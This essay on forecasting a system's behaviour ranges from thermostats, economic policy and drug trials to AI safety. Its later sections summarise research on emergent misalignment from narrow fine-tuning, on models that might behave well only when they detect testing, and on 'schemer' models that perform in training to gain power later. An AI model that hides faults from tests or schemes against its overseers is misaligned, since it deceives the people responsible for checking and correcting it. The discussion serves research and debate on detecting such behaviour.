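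This tester already knows almost everything about the lock except the combination, and each failed attempt rules out only one possibility in a million. A locksmith who takes the cover off can read the combination from the wheels. Ladkin and Littlewood described software with a hidden maintenance mode, which is like this lock, as is any program with a secret password.

A limit on the number of states is useless in practice for a modern computer, because a single kilobyte of memory can be in $2^{8192}$ different states, a number with 2,467 digits. Forecasters need more specific knowledge, such as which parts of a system affect which others.

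### When conditions change

Knowledge of the mechanism is most valuable when somebody changes the system or its surroundings, because the record then comes from a situation that no longer exists. A heated room shows how badly a record can mislead. Suppose that each litre of fuel the furnace burns in a day keeps the room 2 degrees warmer than the air outside:

$$T_{\text{room}} = T_{\text{outside}} + 2F$$

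A thermostat adjusts a furnace's fuel to keep a room at 20 degrees. The furnace burns 5 litres on a day when it is 10 degrees outside, and 15 litres when it is −10. A winter's readings would show no relation between fuel use and room temperature, because the room stayed at 20 however much fuel was burned. If the landlord concludes that the fuel makes no difference and cuts it off when it is −10 outside, the room will cool to −10.

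A hundred winters of readings would not have prevented this mistake, because the thermostat was working on every day of the record. The statistician could have avoided it by learning what a furnace does, or by turning the furnace off for one evening. Deliberately changing the conditions can reveal part of a system's mechanism even to someone who never looks inside it, which is much of the reason a drug trial is more informative than a long list of patients who happened to take the drug.

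The economist Robert Lucas made a similar argument about government policy in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists at the time predicted the effects of new policies with large statistical models fitted to past data. Lucas objected that the relations in these models came from people's decisions, which depend partly on the policies they expect. A new policy changes what people expect, so it can change the relations used to predict its effects. This argument became known as the Lucas critique.

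One of his main examples was the relation between inflation and unemployment. When prices rise faster than workers expected when they agreed their wages, labour becomes cheap and employers hire more people. An invented equation shows what follows, with unemployment $u$, inflation $\pi$ and expected inflation $\pi^e$ all in per cent:

$$u = 5 - 0.5\,(\pi - \pi^e)$$

As long as inflation varies around 2% and everyone expects 2%, the data will show unemployment falling by half a point for each extra point of inflation. A government that assumes this relation is fixed might hold inflation at 6% in the hope of cutting unemployment from 5% to 3%. This would work at first, but once people came to expect 6% inflation, unemployment would return to 5% and inflation would still be 6%.

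The old relation can still give good forecasts while the policy stays the same, just as the thermostat's record predicts the room temperature perfectly until somebody cuts the fuel. To forecast the effects of a new policy, Lucas wanted economists to rely on things the policy would not change, such as what people want and what they can produce. That is sound advice, but an economist with the wrong theory of how people form expectations will still make a bad forecast.

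Conditions can also change because somebody adds a new ingredient. Anders Sandberg, who studies the risks of emerging technologies, gives the example of nuclear chain reactions. When a uranium atom splits, it releases two or three neutrons, which may split other atoms. If each split causes $k$ more on average, one split leads to $k^n$ after $n$ rounds. After 1,000 rounds, a reaction with $k = 0.99$ shrinks to about 0.00004 of its original size, while one with $k = 1.01$ grows to about 21,000 times its original size.

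In a lump of natural uranium, $k$ stays below 1 however large the lump is, because more than 99% of it is uranium-238, which absorbs too many of the neutrons. Someone who tried larger and larger lumps would fail every time, and Laplace's rule would make them more and more confident that the next attempt would fail too. They would be right about natural uranium alone, but wrong about plutonium and about uranium surrounded by a *moderator* such as graphite. A moderator slows the neutrons to speeds at which they split the rare uranium-235 much more easily.

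Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved a chain reaction with natural uranium and graphite in December 1942. They built the pile layer by layer and measured the neutrons as they went. They used theory to extrapolate from these measurements of the unfinished pile, and predicted roughly which layer would make the reaction self-sustaining.

### Genetic evidence and the success of drugs

These examples make knowing the mechanism look a little more useful than it is, because we now know which mechanism was right. At the time, forecasters often have a plausible mechanism that turns out to be wrong or incomplete. In the 1980s, doctors knew that patients who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, and many prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, hoping to save lives. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, more than twice as many patients died on two of these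 drugs as on a placebo.

Drug development is a good place to test whether partial knowledge of a mechanism improves forecasts on average, because companies start thousands of projects and only about 10% of those that reach human trials end in an approved drug. In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) examined 29,476 pairs of a drug target (usually the gene for the protein the drug acts on) and a disease. They counted a pair as having genetic support if research on human genetics had linked the same gene to the same disease or a very similar one, which was true of 2,166 pairs (7.3%).

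Among projects that entered human trials, those with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to produce a marketed drug. If 10% of all projects succeed, roughly 23% would succeed with genetic support and 9% without it. Knowing that a gene affects a disease reveals only part of what a drug will do in the body, and more than three quarters of the supported projects would still fail. But even this partial knowledge of the mechanism would be very useful to anyone choosing between projects.

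Some of the details suggest that knowing the cause is what helps. The ratio was highest, at 3.7, when the evidence came from diseases that a fault in a single gene can cause, where the gene's role is usually clearest. It also rose as researchers became more certain which gene was responsible for a link. Genetic support made the most difference in phase 2 and 3 trials, where companies find out whether a drug works. This fits the estimate in *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* (2026) that about half of drug failures come from a lack of efficacy. But the benefit varied across medicine, and the ratio was above 2 in only 11 of the 17 fields that Minikel and colleagues compared.

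Most of the genetic links were discovered only after companies had chosen their targets. The companies therefore could not have put extra effort into those projects because of the genetic evidence, which makes the comparison more convincing in one respect. But *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* warns that such retrospective studies leave unclear how much genetic support would help a company choose its next target. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, found that genetic evidence also predicts later successes for diseases with a clear single-gene cause.

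Linking a gene to a disease also does not mean that a treatment will follow. Minikel and colleagues found that 4 of the 19 genes behind single-gene forms of type 2 diabetes were the targets of marketed drugs. Of the 645 genes that two recent surveys of large populations had newly linked to the disease, only 2 were. The genetic evidence is much more useful for comparing drugs that companies already have reason to test than for picking a good target from a long list of genes.

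### Narrow training and broad changes in AI models

AI developers often *fine-tune* a finished model, which means training it further on a fairly small set of examples. They know what the examples contain, but they also want to know how else the training will change the model. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. When they then asked it questions unrelated to code, some of its answers praised dictators or recommended crimes. They called this effect emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned when its behaviour conflicts with what its developers intended.

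The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions, and 6% of the time on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the team chose the eight afterwards because the answers were interesting, so 6% is probably the fairer figure. In a control experiment, the team framed nearly identical insecure code as material for a security course, and the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause it.

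Nobody could have predicted this from the record, because GPT-4o's earlier answers to general questions predated the fine-tuning, and testing the fine-tuned model on coding tasks would have revealed only bad code.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside the model. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks down the first network's internal activity into many components called features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often guess what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most. Out of 2.1 million features, Wang and colleagues picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning. They then strengthened each of these in the original model to see which would make it misbehave, and weakened the most promising ones in the fine-tuned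 models to see which would make them stop.

Wang and colleagues ended up with ten features. The one with the strongest effect responds mainly to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. They suggest that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. A nasty character is more likely to give bad advice about cars, for example, so training on bad car advice strengthens that character. The model's answers about money, health and politics then change too, because the same character has views on those subjects.

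If this is right, the feature should help forecast misalignment, and in one experiment it did. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad examples. Misaligned answers first appeared when bad examples made up 25% of the health advice data or 75% of the code data. But the toxic persona feature had already become much more active at 5%, when behavioural tests found no misaligned answers.

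Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was an easy case. They already knew what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for, a grader could easily recognise it, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. They also repeated the first step of their search without the test questions, looking only at which features became more active on the training examples. The toxic persona feature and three features connected with sarcasm were among the top 100. A person could go through 100 features by hand, but would still have to recognise which ones mattered.

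Later studies partly support the explanation. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), the features that grew stronger in several models included ones for manipulation, sarcasm, role-play and attempts to get round a model's restrictions. But most of the features that changed had no obvious connection with misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found some signs that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards.

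Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, went further and tried to block the cause. Before any harmful fine-tuning, he compared a smaller model's activity when its instructions described the speaker as reckless with its activity when they described the speaker as careful. He found a small set of directions in the activity that seemed to represent this kind of character. When he removed these directions throughout the fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the character directions to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. This is strong evidence that the directions cause misalignment, but it comes from a single model. Removing them also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained on, which may partly explain the drop in misaligned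 answers.

The effect is less general than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 other models, both with more than 200 billion weights. The persona explanation alone does not explain why most of the smaller models resisted it. They also found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the misalignment while keeping 93% of the new skill on average. The result of the security-course control doesn't always replicate. When Nadaf fine-tuned his model on Betley and colleagues' two sets of code, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned with the insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% with the educational version.

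Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, show how easily an experiment of this kind can mislead. They trained a model on bad financial advice, then on good advice, and then on bad advice again. At first, about 40 good examples seemed to correct the model so well that the second round of bad advice had little effect. Then they noticed that the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, the second round also took effect. A sudden turn in the model's weights, which earlier researchers had linked to the onset of misalignment, did not consistently match the changes in behaviour either. Measured rates of misalignment are also uncertain, since *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that they depend on the choice of judge, threshold and questions.

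This work gives forecasters much stronger grounds for a general warning than for any particular number. The warning is that narrow training can change behaviour far outside its subject, at least in some large models. People can sometimes detect the change inside the model before it appears in the answers, but they can't yet use the persona explanation to predict which new model will be affected, or how badly.

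### Limits that remain when the mechanism is known

Complete knowledge of a mechanism still leaves some questions about the future without an answer. The double pendulum was one example, and a simple rule of arithmetic shows how fast the trouble can grow. Take a number between 0 and 1 and keep applying

$$x_{\text{next}} = 4x(1-x)$$

There is nothing hidden here, and anyone with a pocket calculator can follow the mechanism. Now write $x$ as $\sin^2(\pi t)$, with $t$ between 0 and 1. By the double-angle formula,

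$$4\sin^2(\pi t)\cos^2(\pi t) = \sin^2(2\pi t)$$

So each step doubles $t$, dropping any whole-number part, and doubles any error in $t$ too. After 33 steps, an initial error of one part in ten billion grows to $2^{33} \times 10^{-10}$, or about 0.86, which is almost the whole range, so the forecast is useless. Measuring the starting value ten times more precisely adds only three or four steps to the forecast, because $2^3$ is 8 and $2^4$ is 16.

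The same rule gives excellent forecasts of other things. The number will never leave the range from 0 to 1. For almost every starting value, the proportion of time it spends below any level $x$ in the long run is

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{x}$$

The value therefore spends about 20% of its time below 0.1, another 20% above 0.9, and only 6% between 0.45 and 0.55. Knowing the mechanism doesn't help someone predict the value at step 100 unless they also know the starting value with enormous precision, but they can get a good estimate of how often the value will be dangerously high without knowing where it started.

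Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code, then runs for ever if the prediction is that it will stop, and stops if the prediction is that it will run for ever. The procedure would be wrong about this program either way. The argument extends to many other questions about long-run behaviour, such as whether a program will ever delete a particular file.

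Turing's result rules out a method that works for every program, but we can still be sure about some programs. A program that counts down from ten and then exits, for example, will clearly stop. In 2009, a team in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The core has several thousand lines of code, and the team designed it with the proof in mind. Developers who need certainty can write programs simple enough to prove things about, and refuse to use others. Turing's result also assumes unlimited memory. On a real computer, one could in principle find out whether a program stops by running it until it either stopped or repeated a state, but a single kilobyte has $2^{8192}$ possible states, so this could take far too long.

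A neural network usually does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each output, so that calculation is known to end. For some small networks, it is even possible to prove properties that hold for all possible inputs. In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues (2017) proved several properties of networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. One was that the network's score for a certain piece of advice stays below a fixed limit whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The proof was possible because they could write this property as an inequality between numbers. Nobody knows how to write an inequality for "gives no harmful advice", and large language models are vastly bigger than the networks in that work. These obstacles are much more practical than Turing's.

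### What interpretability can establish

Researchers in *interpretability* try to work out how trained models produce their outputs by studying what happens inside them. In April 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set out the case for it in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wanted something like an MRI scanner for AI, precise enough to reveal a model's inner workings in full, and he set Anthropic the goal of being able to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He also argued that opacity keeps AI out of uses where a single mistake could be very costly, because developers can't put a limit on how badly a model might go wrong. (He called this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology, which seems too strong if lithium counts as technology.)

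A scanner like that would be most valuable against deception. A model might learn to behave well when there are signs of testing and differently at other times. It would be a version of Moore's second machine, with exactly the same test record as a trustworthy model. More tests of the same kind would never expose it, but someone who could read its inner workings might find the part that recognises tests.

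Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, expected much less. In a personal post the following month, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025), he wrote that he did not think current lines of research would produce highly reliable ways to check the safety of superintelligent systems, through interpretability or anything else. He still thought the work worth funding as one layer of defence among several. He also complained of a double standard, in which people dismiss tests of behaviour because a clever model could fool them, but put their hopes in interpretability even though its methods can fail too.

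Nanda later became more pessimistic about the field's original ambition. Wiblin's introduction to an interview with him reports that he considers the most ambitious version "probably dead". *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, December 2025) explained why his team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely. They would choose tasks on which they could measure success and use whatever method worked best. He was influenced in part by Anthropic research on a model's awareness of being tested, where a simple way of adjusting the model's internal activity had worked better than more complex methods. Talking to 80,000 Hours, he also praised *probes*, simple classifiers trained to recognise something in a model's internal activity, as a "really boring technique" that works.

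Amodei and Nanda both want more of this research, and much of the distance between them comes down to how often a tool would miss a real problem. Suppose 10% of models have a certain hidden fault. A tool detects the fault in 80% of the models that have it, and gives a false alarm for 5% of those that don't. If it raises the alarm, the probability of a fault rises from 10% to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 0.64$$

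That is more than enough to justify holding back a model for a closer look. If the tool finds nothing, the probability falls to about 2%, which is a substantial improvement but far from proof of safety. To bring it down to one in a million, the tool would have to miss fewer than 1 in 100,000 of the faulty models. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would require testing the tool on about 350,000 models known to have the fault, without a single miss. The limits of failure-free testing therefore apply to the tools used to inspect a system as well as to the system itself.

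The target date for Amodei's goal has not yet arrived, but research on emergent misalignment up to the autumn of 2026 looks more like what Nanda expected. Wang and colleagues found a feature that gave early warning of a known problem, and Nadaf could produce or prevent the misbehaviour by changing a small part of the model's activity. Both results improve on watching only the model's answers. But Rao and colleagues found that an internal sign of misalignment did not reliably accompany the behaviour, and none of this work comes close to fully explaining a model. The evidence supports only tentative conclusions either way, because Nadaf and Rao both used the same fairly small model from 2024, and methods may improve.

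A tool that misses one fault in five can still be very useful alongside other checks. If tests of behaviour also miss a fifth of faulty models, with the same rate of false alarms, and the two checks miss faults independently, then a model that passes both has about a 0.5% probability of the fault. If both checks miss the same faulty models, the second adds almost nothing. The value of using both therefore depends heavily on whether the faulty models that behave well under test are also the ones whose inner workings are hardest to read. A model that has learned to hide a fault from one kind of check could well be harder to catch with the other.

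## Assigning probabilities without knowing the mechanism

A regulator may have to judge a new system before it has much of a track record and before anyone can explain how it works. The engineer with the boxes could base her prior on earlier boxes from the same factory, but someone without such a history needs another source. The oldest suggestion is to assign every possibility the same probability.

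### The principle of indifference

The principle of indifference assigns equal probability to possibilities when the evidence gives no reason to favor one over another. If exactly one of $k$ such possibilities is true, each gets a probability of $1/k$. *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018) traces the idea to the Swiss mathematician Jakob Bernoulli and the name to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who discussed it in 1921. Laplace's rule of succession, which uses a uniform prior, depends on the same idea.

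The principle is hard to do without in simple cases. If a guest left her passport in one of a hotel's 200 rooms and nobody remembers which, 1 in 200 is a sensible probability that it is in room 73, even though the room wasn't chosen at random.

The trouble starts when people can list the possibilities in more than one way. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave the standard example in 1989. A factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 metre long, and we know nothing else about it. What is the chance that the next cube has a side of at most half a metre?

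| Indifferent over | Possible values | Values for a side of at most half a metre | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length of a side | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Area of a face | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Volume | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1/8 | 1/8 |

The three rows describe the same cubes. A person who knows nothing about the lengths also knows nothing about the volumes, so she has no reason to prefer one row to another. Someone who wanted a particular answer could also choose a different power of the length. Treating all values of the tenth power as equally likely gives a probability of about 1 in 1,000, and doing the same with the tenth root gives 0.93.

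The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand had found the same problem a century earlier. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two ends at random on the circle, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it perpendicular to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

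*Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (2014) defends the principle, arguing that the question has a single answer once somebody states it unambiguously and applies indifference at the point where the randomising happens. In the cube factory, that would mean finding out whether a worker sets the length by spinning a dial or pours a random amount of metal into an adjustable mould. The physicist E. T. Jaynes hoped to avoid needing such facts by extending indifference to everything the question leaves open, but *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (2015) objects that his method still depends on how someone selects the chords. If so, applying the principle safely requires some knowledge of the mechanism, which the forecaster doesn't have.

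Using a short list of separate possibilities doesn't remove the difficulty, because it may be the wrong list, as *Against Self-Location* (2024) points out. Quantum physics provides a testable example. On one interpretation, measurements split the world into branches, one for each sequence of results. *Typical Worlds* (2019) explains that giving every branch the same probability produces the wrong predictions. For example, if a particle goes left in 90% of measurements and right in 10%, a single measurement has one branch for each result, and indifference would give each branch a probability of one half.

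Data can make the choice of description much less important. Suppose an engineer treats as equally likely all values of the chance that a system passes one test. Before any testing, she gives it a probability of 1/2 of passing the next one. If she instead treats as equally likely all values of the chance that it passes two tests in a row, which is the square of the first chance, she starts at 2/3. After ten passes, the two probabilities are 11/12 and 12/13, or 0.917 and 0.923. Statisticians with plenty of data can therefore use such priors without much worry. *An attempt at reading Keynes' Treatise on Probability* (2010) describes priors today as reference tools for handling data rather than expressions of truth. Without much data, the forecast depends mostly on the prior, so an arbitrary choice of description can determine it.

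### Statements about which nobody knows anything

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander has claimed that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. His example, from an exchange with the economist Tyler Cowen about the risks of AI, is the statement "bloxors are greeblic". The words mean nothing, so there is no reason to favour the statement over its denial.

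Someone who gave this statement 5% would need a reason to think it false. But suppose someone who gave it 50% learns that every bloxor is exactly one of greeblic, plomish or dask. She can't give each of these 50%, because they would add up to 150%, so the principle of indifference now gives each 1/3. Her probability has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3, although she has learned only how the language divides bloxors up and nothing about what they are like. So the 50% came from dividing the possibilities into a statement and its denial, much as the 1/2 in the cube factory came from measuring the sides.

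Alexander could fairly reply that she was no longer totally uncertain once she knew about the three kinds, but his claim would then apply only to statements that nobody understands. People who ask about a new drug understand the question. If they gave a 50% chance to the drug damaging each of ten organs, and treated these as independent, the chance that it harmed none of them would be $0.5^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024. Nobody would run a trial on those odds. They already know enough about livers, doses and earlier drugs to move a long way from 50%, even if they have no idea how this drug works.

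### Counting the possible designs

A *counting argument* is an attempt to forecast a system's behaviour from the number of inner designs it could have. Its premises are that many different designs would produce the good behaviour observed so far, and that most of those designs would behave badly later. Its conclusion is that the system will probably behave badly later.

The two premises are often true. Moore's proof shows that other machines always fit the same test results, and a machine can go wrong after a test in far more ways than it can keep working. But these premises are as true of a kettle as of an AI model, and few people take them as a reason to expect their kettle to fail tomorrow.

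The best-known recent version concerns AI. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asked whether ordinary training might produce a "schemer", a model that performs well in training as a way of gaining power later, for itself or other AIs. He noted that a very wide range of long-term goals could lead a model to do this, such as maximizing paperclips, staples or happiness over all time. A model that does well without scheming needs a goal much closer to what the training rewards. In this sense, the possible models that do well in training include more schemers than non-schemers.

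Under what Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument, we would conclude directly that training will probably select a schemer. He gives more weight to a "hazy" version: there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it.

He doubts the strict version because it runs into the same problem as the cubes example. Suppose a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and Bob went out to eat at one or the other. Treating each restaurant as equally likely gives a probability of 10/11 that he ate Chinese food, while treating each cuisine as equally likely gives 1/2. If Bob loves Mexican food, neither figure is a good estimate. Training may likewise favour one kind of model even if there are many more of the other kind.

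Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, tried to refute both versions with a parody. A network *overfits* when it gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. There are vastly more ways to do this than to learn the real pattern, so a counting argument predicts that networks will nearly always overfit. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 worked sums. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible totals, so the number of functions that get all 992 sums right is

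$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000 - 992}$$

Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to most other sums, yet the network did learn to add numbers it had not seen.

Networks that fit their training data but do badly on new examples exist, and they are not hard to find for someone who looks for them. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers trained networks to fail this way and found many that were nearly perfect on the training data but close to random guessing on new examples. Ordinary training, starting from the same kind of network, passed close to these and ended at one that got 98.5% of new examples right. So training does not sample evenly from the designs that fit the data.

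In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares the mistake to a creationist argument that useful proteins are too rare for evolution to have found them. Evolution modifies proteins that already work instead of drawing at random from all possible ones. The proteins that let us see red and green, for example, are about 96% alike. AI developers also start from what they have, including data people produced and earlier models they have studied.

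One reply from defenders of counting arguments is that Belrose and Pope should have counted settings of a network's weights rather than functions. A simple function usually corresponds to many more settings than a complicated one does. Carlsmith describes work by Chris Mingard and colleagues, who found that in some cases training behaves roughly as if someone drew random weights repeatedly until a network fitted the data. In those cases, counting weight settings would correctly predict that networks learn to add. It is a separate question whether most of the settings that produce a capable, well-behaved model belong to schemers, and nobody knows how to do that count.

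The evidence about overfitting is also less reassuring about schemers than it first appears. Researchers detect overfitting by testing a network on new examples of the same kind. A schemer would pass such a test because it would behave well as long as it believed it was being tested. The success of ordinary networks shows that training strongly favors some kinds of network over others, but schemers might be among the kinds it favors.

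*counting arguments in ai safety*, a post from May 2026, applied Bertrand's chord to the goals of AI systems. One reader objected that the choice of measure hardly matters, because goals friendly to people would be rare on almost any measure not designed to favour them. The post's author replied that very few of the possible DNA sequences for a creature at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet mice and most cleverer animals have legs because the process that produced them favoured legs. The author accepted that counting provides some evidence, but wanted it to carry less weight the further the counted space is from the way people train models.

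### Weighting by simplicity

Most people who repair a counting argument give simpler designs more weight, which can reverse the result. Suppose one good design and 1,000 bad ones fit a system's record. The good design follows one rule throughout, while each bad design follows the same rule until some trigger appears, so its description is longer. If a design's weight halves with every extra bit (binary digit) its description needs, each bad design gets less weight than the good one.

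| Extra bits in each bad design | Probability of a bad design |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 99.9% |
| 5 | 97% |
| 10 | 49% |
| 15 | 3% |
| 20 | 0.1% |

The record and the number of designs are the same in every row. Fifteen bits, about two letters of ordinary computer text, are enough to reduce the risk of failure from near certainty to 3%.

The number of bad designs that fit the record still matters. Fifteen bits can specify 32,768 additions to the rule. If all of them, instead of only 1,000, gave bad designs that fitted the record, the combined weight of those designs would equal that of the good design, and the probability would go back up to 50%. One reply to Belrose and Pope calls counting and simplicity two sides of the same coin, because a short description leaves the remaining bits free to take any value.

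The weights could also favour the bad designs. Carlsmith discusses an argument that schemers can have simpler goals, since almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming. In the example, if each bad design were five bits *shorter* than the good one, the chance of a good design would be about 1 in 32,000.

The choice of weights therefore needs a justification, and an appeal to simplicity alone doesn't provide one, because the length of a description depends on the language. An engineer whose language had a single short word for "works until the first frost" could describe a defective box as briefly as a sound one. Mathematicians have proved that description lengths in any two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, so the choice of language matters little for very long descriptions. But that fixed number can easily be more than the fifteen bits that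 determined the result in the table. If one chooses a language in which likely designs get short descriptions, then, as Belrose and Pope point out, "simpler" merely means "more likely", and the argument is circular.

Evidence about how the system came to exist is a better justification for a probability. Belrose and Pope point to findings that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that nobody was watching. Carlsmith roughly estimated that representing a concept like honesty might take up a millionth of a large model's weights, so a schemer would save at most about that much by having a simpler goal. The extra reasoning it needs to decide to play along might take 10 of the 10,000 steps the model has for each input, or a thousandth. He concluded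 that the extra reasoning probably outweighs the saving.

On that comparison, Carlsmith and his critics agree that training should favour non-schemers, but their estimates differ widely. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human model trained with the basic methods of the time, while Belrose and Pope put it at "perhaps 0.1% or less". Much of the difference comes from Carlsmith's view that a model could acquire a schemer's goal early and then get stuck with it, even if training would have favoured another kind of model in a direct comparison. Belrose and Pope's objections to counting arguments don't settle whether this happens. Carlsmith called his 25% a gut estimate, and the 0.1% has no calculation behind it either.

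Belrose and Pope are right that a count of designs is not a probability, since turning one into the other requires an assumption about which designs the process tends to produce, but their essay's title goes too far. Someone who knows almost nothing about which models training tends to produce, but knows that many kinds of bad model would pass every test so far, has some reason to give those models more than a negligible probability. An experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023) fits this middle position. A game-playing program trained with a coin always at the right-hand end of the level learned to go right instead of fetching the coin. The unintended goal was a real danger, but moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training rounds was enough to fix it.

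### Choosing what to compare with

A forecaster can look up how similar past events turned out instead of imagining possible designs. Those events are her *reference class*, and the proportion with a given outcome is the *base rate*. This ties the forecast to real events, but she still has to decide what counts as similar.

Suppose an insurer finds that 5% of a city's drivers have an accident each year. The rate is 3% among retired drivers and 12% among drivers of sports cars. A retired man asks the insurer to cover his sports car. The insurer would estimate his risk as below average if it used retired drivers as the reference class and well above average if it used sports car drivers, even though both rates are accurate.

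The insurer could look only at retired people with sports cars. If 4 out of 40 had an accident, the base rate is 10%, but with so few drivers the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 24%. Restricting the class further, to retired men with the same model of car who live on the same street, would leave nobody to count. Narrowing the class removes irrelevant cases but eventually leaves too few to learn from.

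Knowing the mechanism can help a forecaster choose a class. If the insurer knew that sports cars have more accidents only because their owners drive fast at night, and that this man drives to the golf club on Sunday mornings, the 3% would be the better guide. Similarly, the genetic evidence about drugs identified a feature that affects success, so companies had a better class to use than "all drugs in human trials".

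The psychologist and forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has defended the use of reference classes even for events that look unique. In 2015, no country had left the euro, so a Greek exit had no precedent. But a forecaster could compare it with failed negotiations, countries withdrawing from international agreements, or forced changes of currency. These classes are quite different, so forecasters who use several at least learn how much their estimate depends on the choice of class.

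People who estimate the risk that AI will cause human extinction have a harder task. They might compare humans with other species, most of which have gone extinct. Or they might compare AI with earlier technologies that transformed society, such as those of the industrial revolution, all of which humanity has survived. These comparisons suggest very different probabilities, and neither includes a case of a species building machines more capable than itself.

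### Are estimates of existential risk any use?

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) concluded that governments should not base policy on such estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that forecasts can be useful to companies or as an academic exercise. But they argued that a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and that nobody can give one for a figure like 10%.

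A forecaster could justify such a figure from past cases, but Narayanan and Kapoor found none similar enough. She could also derive it from a theory, as astronomers can for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, know how much rarer larger ones are, and can estimate how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it.

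Only personal judgement remains, and it varies widely from person to person. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament lasting several months in which AI experts and people with excellent forecasting records tried to persuade one another, though few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, with the middle half of them between 0.25% and 12%. The forecasters' median was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave figures very close to zero.

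Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that one can't simply trust the forecasters who have done best in the past. They imagined a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never gives a figure below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that someone who reports the true probabilities is better, because the two differ only on very unlikely events, and then by less than one percentage point.

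They go too far in concluding that nobody could detect such a habit. Pooling all of a person's forecasts into one score is a poor way to look for it, but if someone has given 1% to 300 unrelated events and none of them happened, the rule of three suggests that she has been setting her figures too high. This check requires hundreds of events with known outcomes, though, and an estimate of extinction by 2100 will not have a known outcome for decades. Doing well on 300 unlikely election results also would not show that a forecaster has any skill at predicting AI.

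A comment on the essay adds that a risk estimate depends on how much prevention the forecaster assumes. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids as if nobody tried to stop one. If they assumed that people would deflect any dangerous asteroid, the estimated risk would be near zero, but that would be a bad reason to cancel the deflection programme. AI has no obvious equivalent of the estimate without prevention, because the developers who make systems more capable also work on controlling them. Two people who estimate the risk of disaster from AI at 1% and 10% may be assuming different amounts of effort to prevent it.

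Refusing to give a number does not make the risk small, however. A government that does nothing because it distrusts every estimate acts the same way as one that thinks the risk is negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help over a range of possible risks and be worthwhile on balance even if the risk is negligible. But they also wrote that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. Another commenter asked how they could be confident of this if nobody can forecast the risk, and why a policy should have to do well when the risk is negligible but not when it is high.

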